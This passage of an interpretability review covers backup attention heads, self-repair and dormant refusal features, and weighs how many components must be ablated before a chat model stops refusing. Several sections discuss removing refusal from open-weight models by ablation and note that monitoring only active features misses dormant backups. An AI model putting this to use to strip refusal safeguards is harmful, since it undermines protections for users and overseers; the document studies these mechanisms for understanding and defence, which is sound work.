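Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first known backups in a language model by accident. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traces how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. In its circuit of 26 attention heads, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. On average, the model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one.

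Several kinds of head in the circuit had more than one copy, so the team replaced the outputs of all the known name movers with averages to check whether they had missed any. This should have greatly reduced the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the output, and named the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name. Real backups may therefore have other roles until the primary heads are removed, unlike B in the toy model.

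The usual test of faithfulness did not detect that backups were missing. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the final circuit, which included them, was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced the test of completeness. The final circuit still failed the hardest version of this test, in which they searched for the removals that made the circuit and the model differ most. Some removals produced a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

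They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout turned out not to be necessary. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They named it after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

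Their evidence came from comparing two measures of a layer's importance:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer, with every other layer held at its normal value.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when one replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers respond.

Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. Measuring its direct effect is closer to Halpern's test, because everything else is held at its actual value. McGrath and colleagues suggest using actual causality to decide which component is responsible for an output.

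The team measured both effects for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. Later components were making up for the loss. In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 caused those of layer 20 to contribute more to the answer.

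There are two ways for this to happen, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with an equation:

y = x + f

Here the output y is the sum of x, the layer's contribution, which is normally u, and f, the contribution of later layers. In self-repair, f is 0 while x has its normal value and becomes u if x is removed, so y is always u. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. Removing x doesn't change y in either case, but only self-repair is preemption. In erasure, the later layers stop cancelling x when it is removed, but they don't take over its role.

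When part of Chinchilla is removed, some later components take over its task, and others that normally push the leading answer down push less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in how the later layers changed. But almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs that reduced their usual suppression of the leading answer. The paper's most impressive figure therefore mainly reflects weaker suppression, and the evidence for backups that take over a task comes from earlier layers.

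Ablation never happens when people use the model, so it is unclear why training would produce a defence against it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that still work without them.

### Self-repair across model families

McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers, on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For most of these they used a million tokens. They measured self-repair as

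self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For many heads in later layers, models in every family partly compensated for the head's removal, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated and did better without the head. A fixed rule such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired" is therefore inaccurate.

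Some of the repair had nothing to do with other components. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, a step known as LayerNorm. A head that is helping to predict the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows:

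change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the sizes before and after the removal. Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the 0.5 that the head contributed, although no other component has responded to the removal.

The clearest evidence comes from attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only LayerNorm comes after those heads, yet Rushing and Nanda still found repair there. Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this a rough indication because the figure is sensitive to how one handles extreme values.

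They also found erasure at the level of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of the effect lost when a head was removed. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher looking for a head's single backup may find a different one each time. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined.

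### Finding a dormant backup

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and seeing what changed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a general method and proved that something like it is necessary.

The toy model can also include a component C that has no influence on refusal. In an ordinary run, B and C are both off, and removing or slightly nudging either one changes nothing. Any score that depends only on such measurements must therefore be the same for B and C. They behave differently only when A is missing, because removing B then stops the refusal, while removing C still changes nothing.

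Conditional co-ablation starts from a primary set S that the researcher supplies. For every other component u it computes

score of u = E(removing u when S is already gone) − E(removing u from the intact model)

E is the size of the resulting change in the model's output probabilities. If we write 1 for losing the refusal and 0 for keeping it, B scores 1 − 0 = 1 and C scores 0 − 0 = 0. A component that is always necessary, such as a late layer that turns the signal into words, scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the subtraction excludes it. The method also captures interactions between u and any combination of members of S without testing the combinations one by one.

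Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S and Wang's eight backups as the targets to find among the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665, and the best using only the damaged model scored 0.767.

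Part of this success comes from how Wang's team chose the eight heads. They picked those with the most direct influence after the name movers were removed, which favours any method that measures what changes after the same removal. In a more persuasive control, Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads, chosen from 5,000 random trios to match the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. The score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

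The team also ran a version of Halpern's test and found that the backups do part of the repair. In the intact model the right name led by 2.57 logits, and removing the name movers lowered this to 2.29. Freezing the eight documented backups at their values from the intact model lowered it by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads their own method ranked highest instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads (with a large spread).

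But GPT-2 is far from the toy model. The documented backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 without the name movers, so preemption was only partial. With the name movers removed and the backups frozen, the right name still led by about 1.7 logits on average. For many prompts, then, freezing these eight heads is presumably not enough to make the name movers the actual cause of the right answer, though Halpern's definition allows freezing more.

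Evidence from outside this task is more limited. For four kinds of attention head, including the name movers, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with how much of the repair it carried in a freezing test. The two agreed in 11 of 12 trials, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected to a circuit always worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type, which is a harder comparison.

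### Refusal features that are silent until others fail

The main evidence of dormant backups for refusal comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025). They identified sparse autoencoder features on which refusal depended in two chat models, 110 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. But 77 of the Llama features (70 per cent) and 1,656 of the Gemma features (65 per cent) were inactive on the harmful prompts for which they were supposed to be critical.

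When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features and left the silent ones alone, the models went back to refusing many of the prompts. They conclude that the silent features switch on when the active ones are missing, and they confirmed that many do. A developer who monitored only features active on harmful prompts would miss most of these silent features.

It is less clear that the silent features are backups *for refusal*. In Llama, about 72 per cent of them came on at the special marker that opens every text. The marker comes before the request, and each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so the request can't affect activity there. A feature that comes on at the marker is therefore responding to the ablation, and isn't a second detector of harm. It might still help to preserve refusal, because later tokens can draw on the marker.

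The evidence from Gemma is better. Its silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for 16 per cent of the activity. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened these features during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it. These features are therefore an inducing set for refusal. The same experiment on Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no". Both results also depend on the particular autoencoders used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained from different starting points share only about 30 per cent of their features.

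### Whether backups are artefacts of ablation

Rushing and Nanda raise the most serious objection to this evidence. Ablation can put a network into a state that no input could produce. The model was not trained for such states, so what looks like a backup may be an accident. They first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but then found that the part of the repair due to LayerNorm was a by-product of arithmetic. Other parts might have similarly mundane explanations.

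The objection defeats the LayerNorm part of the evidence and probably applies to the Llama features that activate at the opening marker, but it is much weaker against the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm divisor at its normal value, their method identified the backups even better, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, while other heads' growth shrank. If the backups were merely reacting to an unnatural state, the equally damaging removals of other heads should have activated them too.

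There is also evidence from runs without ablation. Rushing and Nanda observed the "backup" heads moving names on ordinary text, so this is part of their normal behaviour. In indirect object identification, other heads move the names first. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names as well. They tentatively suggest that a signal in the stream marks the task as still to do, and that the first capable head does the task and cancels the signal, so later heads don't act. This is early preemption, with the signal in the role of the first assassin's trigger. They add that the loss of some kinds of head does not seem to be repaired at all, so the explanation can't be general.

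Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied ordinary runs on a much larger scale. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be very unlikely by chance. The pattern was absent early in training and then grew. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

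So later layers respond to earlier ones even in an undamaged model, and removing a component will disturb that response. This makes it more plausible that the erasure in Chinchilla is part of normal operation. It is little evidence about backups, because reversing a component's contribution is different from replacing it. Patrawala and colleagues also did not find the pattern in two model families, one of which was GPT-2, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

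The best answer to the objection would be to find natural inputs on which the primary component is inactive and the backup performs the task instead. Rushing and Nanda's observation comes close to this for name moving. For refusal, researchers would need to find harmful prompts on which the usual features stay off and the dormant ones produce the refusal. Until they do, the dormant features are weak evidence about how these models ordinarily refuse.

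Ablation results are better evidence about what happens when someone tampers with a model. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can remove components from it, leaving the model in a state that its training never produced. If dormant features keep the model refusing in that state, they protect it, whether or not they arose by accident.

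## Finding every set of components that can produce the behaviour

The number of components someone would have to remove before a model stops refusing depends on how many separate sets of components can each produce a refusal, because the model still refuses while any one of these sets is intact. A short logical argument makes this relationship exact, provided that adding components to a set that produces a refusal never prevents the refusal.

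### Why sufficient and disabling sets overlap

"Adding never hurts" means that if a set of components produces the behaviour by itself, so does every larger set that contains it. The technical term is monotonicity. When it holds, every sufficient set shares at least one member with every disabling set. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose a sufficient set S and a disabling set D had no members in common.
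- Removing D would then leave all of S in place, so the behaviour would continue, and D would not be a disabling set.

(Both sets have to come from the same prompts and the same kind of ablation.)

If a network has k sufficient sets with no components in common, a disabling set must include at least one component from each, so it has at least k components. This structure is parallel, like k bridges across a river that must all be closed to cut off the far bank.

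Conversely, if a network has k disabling sets with no members in common, every sufficient set must include at least one member of each, so it has at least k members. This is a series structure, like k bridges along a single road, where a traveller must cross every bridge and closing any one blocks the road.

Series structure is the opposite of redundancy, but the two are easy to confuse because in both cases researchers find several sets with no members in common. Suppose one team stops a model from refusing by removing a few heads, and another does so by removing a few neurons. Their results show that refusal needs something from each set, not that the two sets can substitute for each other.

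The bounds don't hold in reverse, because a behaviour can be robust without having two separate mechanisms. For example, a model might have three components and refuse whenever at least two of them are on. It still refuses after losing any one component, so every disabling set has at least two members. But any two pairs drawn from three components overlap, so there are no two separate sufficient sets.

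The logic also gives a quick test for a rival mechanism. If adding components never stops the behaviour, and a set is sufficient but removing it stops the behaviour, then every other sufficient set must share at least one component with it. Such overlapping rivals are still possible, as the two GPT-2 circuits of Chen, Jin and colleagues show. Each circuit meets both conditions, sufficiency and stopping the behaviour when removed, so under this assumption they had to overlap, and they do.

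*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that, if adding components to a sufficient set never stops it from producing the behaviour, the smallest set that shares a component with every disabling set is also the smallest sufficient set. Likewise, the smallest set that shares a component with every sufficient set is the smallest disabling set. Someone with a full list of either kind could therefore work out the smallest set of the other kind without running the network again.

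### When adding a component hurts

The rule fails if some components work against the behaviour. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy network that adds up the outputs of three components. Component A does the whole task, and the other two always output +1 and −1. Removing only the −1 component leaves nothing to cancel the +1, so the output is wrong. The −1 component is therefore a disabling set, and it has no members in common with the sufficient set that contains only A.

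Real models contain suppressing components too, such as the MLPs in Chinchilla that push down the leading answer. The refusal study in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* shows a small sign of the problem. The model refused one more harmful prompt with only the chosen connections working than it did intact, so restoring the rest of the network stopped a refusal on at least one prompt.

Whether the rule fails can depend on the kind of ablation. In the toy network, zeroing the −1 breaks the output, but resampling it (replacing it with its value on another input) changes nothing, because it is −1 on every input. Niels and Iván note that a group of components with constant output can therefore make a circuit look very unfaithful under zeroing and entirely faithful under resampling.

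*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* restores the rule with a stricter definition of sufficiency. A set counts as sufficient only if the output stays close to the full model's whatever values the other components take within their range on a chosen family of inputs. A sufficient set then stays sufficient when a component is added, because the test has already covered that component's normal value. This assumes that values from different inputs can be combined freely, which may produce states that no single input would.

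The researchers used verification software to certify such circuits in small image classifiers. In a classifier with 72 filters, circuits found with zero ablation met a version of this standard 46 per cent of the time. The certified circuits always met it, but each took about 90 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for a zero-ablation circuit. Both kinds kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so neither narrowed down the behaviour's location very much.

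### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Searching for sets directly is slow, so Chen, Yang and colleagues look instead at how individual components combine. They consider a component that receives signals from several others and distinguish three arrangements:

- In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all the senders are.
- In an OR gate, the receiver is active if at least one sender is.
- In an ADDER gate, the receiver's activity is the sum of what the senders contribute.

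The toy transformer has two attention heads that feed one receiver. The receiver takes the sum x of their outputs and applies a function built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each head outputs 1 when it is on, except in the ADDER gate, where one head outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads on | One switched off (noising) | Both heads off | One switched on (denoising) |
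|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

The table shows why Mueller recommends injecting activations as well as removing them. Noising one head misses OR gates because the other head is still on, and denoising one head misses AND gates because the other is still off. Heimersheim and Nanda had already pointed out this asymmetry.

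Chen, Yang and colleagues sort connections by running one search with noising and another with denoising. Connections found only with noising belong to AND gates, those found only with denoising belong to OR gates, and those found with both belong to ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of localisation in models that undergo further training, also combines the two searches.

Most existing searches use noising alone, and their results on an OR gate depend on the algorithm. A greedy search such as ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently deletes those that seem not to matter. It deletes the first member of the gate, which makes the second essential, so it keeps whichever member it tests last. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep, and it also ends up with one member, which depends on its starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection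 while all the others are in place, so it finds neither member.

None of the three gates lets one component switch another off, so none describes preemption. In the earlier model of preemption, B is off on both harmful and harmless prompts as long as A works normally. Noising or denoising B therefore replaces 0 with 0, and the combined method misses it. The method finds A only by denoising, so it classifies A as a member of an OR gate but finds no other member. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as a real example of OR structure, but denoising finds such heads only if they are already partly active in the ordinary run, as GPT-2's are. Finding a fully dormant backup requires something like conditional co-ablation, which removes A first.

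### A worked example

Chen, Yang and colleagues combine the three gates in one small circuit:

B₁ = A₁ AND A₂

B₂ = A₃ OR A₄

C = B₁ + B₂

With everything on, the output C is 2. They look for the smallest faithful circuits, which keep the output at 2 when everything else is removed, and the smallest complete circuits, whose removal brings the output down to 0. (B₁, B₂ and C stay in place throughout, so only the four senders matter.)

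A faithful circuit needs both members of the AND gate but only one member of the OR gate, so the smallest faithful circuits are {A₁, A₂, A₃} and {A₁, A₂, A₄}. A complete circuit needs both members of the OR gate, because either one left out would keep B₂ active. It needs only one member of the AND gate, because removing one is enough to stop B₁. The smallest complete circuits are therefore {A₁, A₃, A₄} and {A₂, A₃, A₄}. None of these four circuits is both faithful and complete.

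The two requirements also set the bar at different heights. Faithfulness asks for the full output of 2, while completeness asks for the removal of all output. It is clearer to fix how much output counts as the behaviour, then list the sufficient and disabling sets that have no member to spare:

| Output that counts as the behaviour | Sufficient sets | Disabling sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | {A₃}, {A₄}, {A₁, A₂} | {A₁, A₃, A₄}, {A₂, A₃, A₄} |
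| The full 2 | {A₁, A₂, A₃}, {A₁, A₂, A₄} | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃, A₄} |

In each row, every sufficient set overlaps with every disabling set, as the proof requires. If an output of 1 is enough, there are three separate sufficient sets, so at least three components must be removed to stop the behaviour. If the behaviour requires the full 2, there are three separate disabling sets, and removing A₁ alone stops it. The circuit is therefore parallel when the required output is 1 and series when it is 2. Similarly, many components might have to be removed before a model stops refusing, even if removing one makes it refuse less firmly.

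### What the gates look like in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small on three tasks. One was indirect object identification. In the other two, the model had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

To check the labels, they removed one or two connections from the same receiver and measured how much the model's output changed. For connections labelled AND, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For those labelled OR, removing one changed it very little. For those labelled ADDER, removing two changed it much more than removing one. These results fit the definitions, although the check partly repeats the noising test that produced the labels.

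The combined method also made the search less arbitrary. The team generated 30 circuits from different random starting points and counted the connections that differed between each pair. For indirect object identification circuits of 5,000 connections, pairs that EdgePruning found with noising alone differed in about 510 more connections than pairs it found with the combined method. The gap was only about 15 for EAP, which misses OR gates altogether and so doesn't select arbitrarily among their members. At least some of the differences between published circuits may therefore come from arbitrary choices between members of the same OR gate.

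Removing a circuit found by the combined method also did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, which the team concede makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. They describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

How common each gate appears to be depends heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections, because it ranks connections by their individual effects and connections in the same gate share their effect. ACDC's balance may also come partly from the experiment's design, which aimed for noising and denoising circuits of equal size. If two circuits are the same size, each must have the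 same number of connections that the other lacks. We therefore can't use these figures to determine what proportion of GPT-2 is redundant.

A more consistent finding is that ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates did. This fits Mueller's concession that components in language models often have additive effects. The team also compared the gates with the known roles of GPT-2's heads in indirect object identification. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one later head, while AND gates joined heads with different roles. This supports the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable copies, though the comparison covers only one task and one search method.

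### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it.
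- It is cardinally minimal if no working circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

A toy network separates them. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines its components with XOR (written ⊕), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Anything combined with itself by XOR gives 0. The six components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the network outputs x₂.

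The circuit {v₁} does this alone and is cardinally minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also outputs x₂, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. Neither component works by itself, so this circuit is subset-minimal, though it isn't the smallest. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is only locally minimal. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works. The complete network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it and removing v₆ doesn't. (The researchers' own example of a merely quasi-minimal circuit leaves out v₆, but removing any one of the other five components breaks that circuit, so it is locally minimal as well.)

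The rule about disjoint sets fails in this network, which has three sufficient sets with no members in common: {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅}. Removing v₁ alone disables the behaviour, because the other components then cancel to 0. At least three removals would be needed if adding components to a sufficient set never stopped it from working. So finding several separate circuits that each work alone doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is robust.

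If adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient, local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent, and a greedy search that tries removing each component once will find a minimal circuit. That circuit may not be the smallest. If {A} and {B, C} are both sufficient and the search tests A first, it will delete A and return {B, C}.

Whether a network counts as minimal also depends on how it is divided into components. Niels and Iván point out that if one treats the +1 and −1 in their network as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the full network isn't minimal. If one treats them as two components, removing either one alone breaks the network, so the full network passes the usual test of minimality, even though removing both would change nothing. Dividing a network into smaller components can therefore make a superfluous part harder to find.

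### Why no fast search can promise the smallest set

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove how hard these searches are for MLPs. They treat each neuron as a component, and ask both about a single input and about every possible input:

| Problem | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient set of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
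| Find a disabling set of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient sets | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Check that the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient set | Fast | Open |

Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method of finding them that stays practical as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The class Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed set means considering every possible input. #P is the corresponding class of counting problems. coNP contains problems in which a "no" is quick to check, as it is here, where a single fatal group of neurons proves that the output is not robust.

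If the usual beliefs about these classes are correct, no fast method can always find the smallest sufficient or disabling set. The same beliefs also rule out a fast method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, one that can bring the ratio of its set's size to the smallest as close to 1 as one likes, and one that succeeds with high probability on every network. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. Because transformers contain MLPs, the results also apply to searches among a transformer's neurons.

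But these results are about the worst case. A particular trained network may have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. To show that a behaviour has more than one sufficient set, a researcher with two candidates only needs to run the model with each. Showing that there are no others is harder, so a claim to have found the only mechanism, or the smallest, needs much stronger support than a claim to have found one.

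Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because a search can remove components in blocks. The search lists the components and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, the search removes half of the rest. If not, it restores half of what it removed. It continues until it has a working circuit and one component whose removal breaks it. With 1,024 attention heads, this takes about ten tests. Going through the heads one by one takes 1,024 tests, and repeating that until every remaining head is essential can take about half a million. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that methods such as ACDC produce interesting results because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many components that do nothing.

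Sometimes one can still prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method that tests every group of up to three components and records the disabling sets. Any sufficient set must include at least one component from each disabling set, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower limit on the size of a circuit. If that smallest set is itself sufficient, no smaller circuit exists. The method sometimes succeeded in small image models. It relies on the rule that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

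The other practical option is to restrict the search to a small group of candidates. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this makes checking robustness manageable, because the computation grows exponentially only with the size of the group. A researcher can test all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of twelve components, but thirty components have more than a billion subsets.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

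In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran such an exhaustive test, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a large Qwen model, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration did not establish whether all 18 were needed, or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

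Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and overwrote their activations at the last token with values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then measured the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate one. A margin below zero means that "Simba" now has a higher logit than "Scar", so the answer has flipped.

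Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped the answer to most questions, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets for each question:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
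| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

The full group of neurons was rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 questions that flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz first tested whether a subset was minimal by removing one neuron at a time, which checks only local minimality, then corrected the test to require that no proper subset of it worked, which is subset-minimality.

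Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive.

But the neurons' effects were roughly additive, which offers a simple explanation. Suppose each of the 12 lowers the margin by 1 logit. If the margin is 3, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so finding two disjoint subsets doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. The subsets may be interchangeable parts of a single mechanism.

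Yavuz's experiment tests for inducing sets, because it inserts activations from another run to produce an answer the model would not otherwise have given. It doesn't show which neurons are sufficient for "Scar" in an ordinary run, or how many one would have to remove to lose that answer. Part of the effect was plain disruption, since inserting values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets by their margins, without checking what the models wrote.

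An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered its margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Each neuron had nearly the same activation on every question, like the constant components in the toy network of Niels and Iván. The margin depended on the signal these neurons supplied, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular question.

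In the zeroing test, eight of the ten questions had disjoint subsets that each produced at least half of the full group's effect. A researcher who relied on zeroing might have reported several redundant mechanisms for recalling capitals. The same mistake is possible with refusal. If zeroing a set of heads stops a model from refusing, but replacing their activations with values from harmless requests doesn't, the heads supply something that refusal depends on, though the model doesn't use them to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

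## When different components count as the same mechanism

Two sets of components with no members in common can each make a model refuse. They may be the same mechanism in two places, or they may produce refusal in quite different ways. A list of their members doesn't show which, so we have to decide what two sets must share to count as the same mechanism. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1960s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. If both really are memory, then memory is multiply realized, meaning that structures of different kinds carry out the same function.

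We can test the philosophers' arguments on a hypothetical model with two sets of components, either of which can produce a refusal on its own. One, the word set, responds to dangerous words such as "bomb". The other, the intent set, responds to signs that the writer wants to hurt someone, whatever words they use. Both add the same refusal signal to the residual stream. A request for help building a bomb to hurt a neighbour activates both.

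### One behaviour, several realizers

Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realization in 1967 to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts his argument that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their brains differ greatly. There is probably no physical state that all of them are in when, and only when, they are in pain, so pain can't be identical to any one such state.

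By the same reasoning, refusal in the imaginary model isn't identical to activity in the word set, because the intent set can also produce refusal. We can still say that the word set alone produces a particular refusal, such as when a request contains "bomb" but no sign of bad intent. Putnam was comparing species, whereas both sets belong to one network. But Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have many realizers even in one person at one moment.

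Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to other sciences, such as economics. He accepted that every event these sciences describe is a physical event, but denied that their categories match those of physics. One could define pain as "the human state or the octopus state or ...", but the list would be too long and varied to appear in a physical law. This is less convincing for a network, because our list has two entries and "ablate the word set and the intent set" is a usable instruction. Fodor's point matters only if the list is very long, for example because different neurons produce the behaviour on almost every prompt.

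David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain might be one state in humans and another in octopuses. He compared this to a lottery that has only one winning number, even though 03 won this week and 61 won last week. These facts are consistent because there is one winning number per week. Similarly, we could name one refusal mechanism for requests with dangerous words and another for requests with bad intentions. That works if each request activates only one of the two sets of components. It doesn't help with the request about the neighbour, which activates both sets in the same model.

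### Whether findings carry over

In 1992 Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental states may have different realizers, but concluded that such states are not proper scientific kinds. A scientific kind should support projection, which means inferring from the cases we have examined to those we haven't. Kim's example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all our samples are jadeite, we can infer little about nephrite. Colin Klein later argued similarly that few discoveries about brittle steel hold for brittle glass.

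If researchers find that the word set fails when a user writes "b0mb", they can't infer that the intent set will fail too, so Kim is right that "refusal in this model is vulnerable to misspelling" would be a bad generalization. But the sets share their last step, so if subtracting the refusal signal stops refusals from the word set, it should also stop refusals from the intent set. Only findings about what happens after the signal carry over from one set to the other. Kim's argument is therefore a reason to describe this model as having two detectors and one output stage, rather than two sets that are separate from beginning to end.

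### Grain, corkscrews and ferrets

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that much apparent multiple realization comes from a mismatch in grain. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely enough that humans and octopuses share them, but describe brain states so finely that any small difference makes a new kind. Bechtel and Mundale claim that mental and neural categories correspond when both are described at the same grain.

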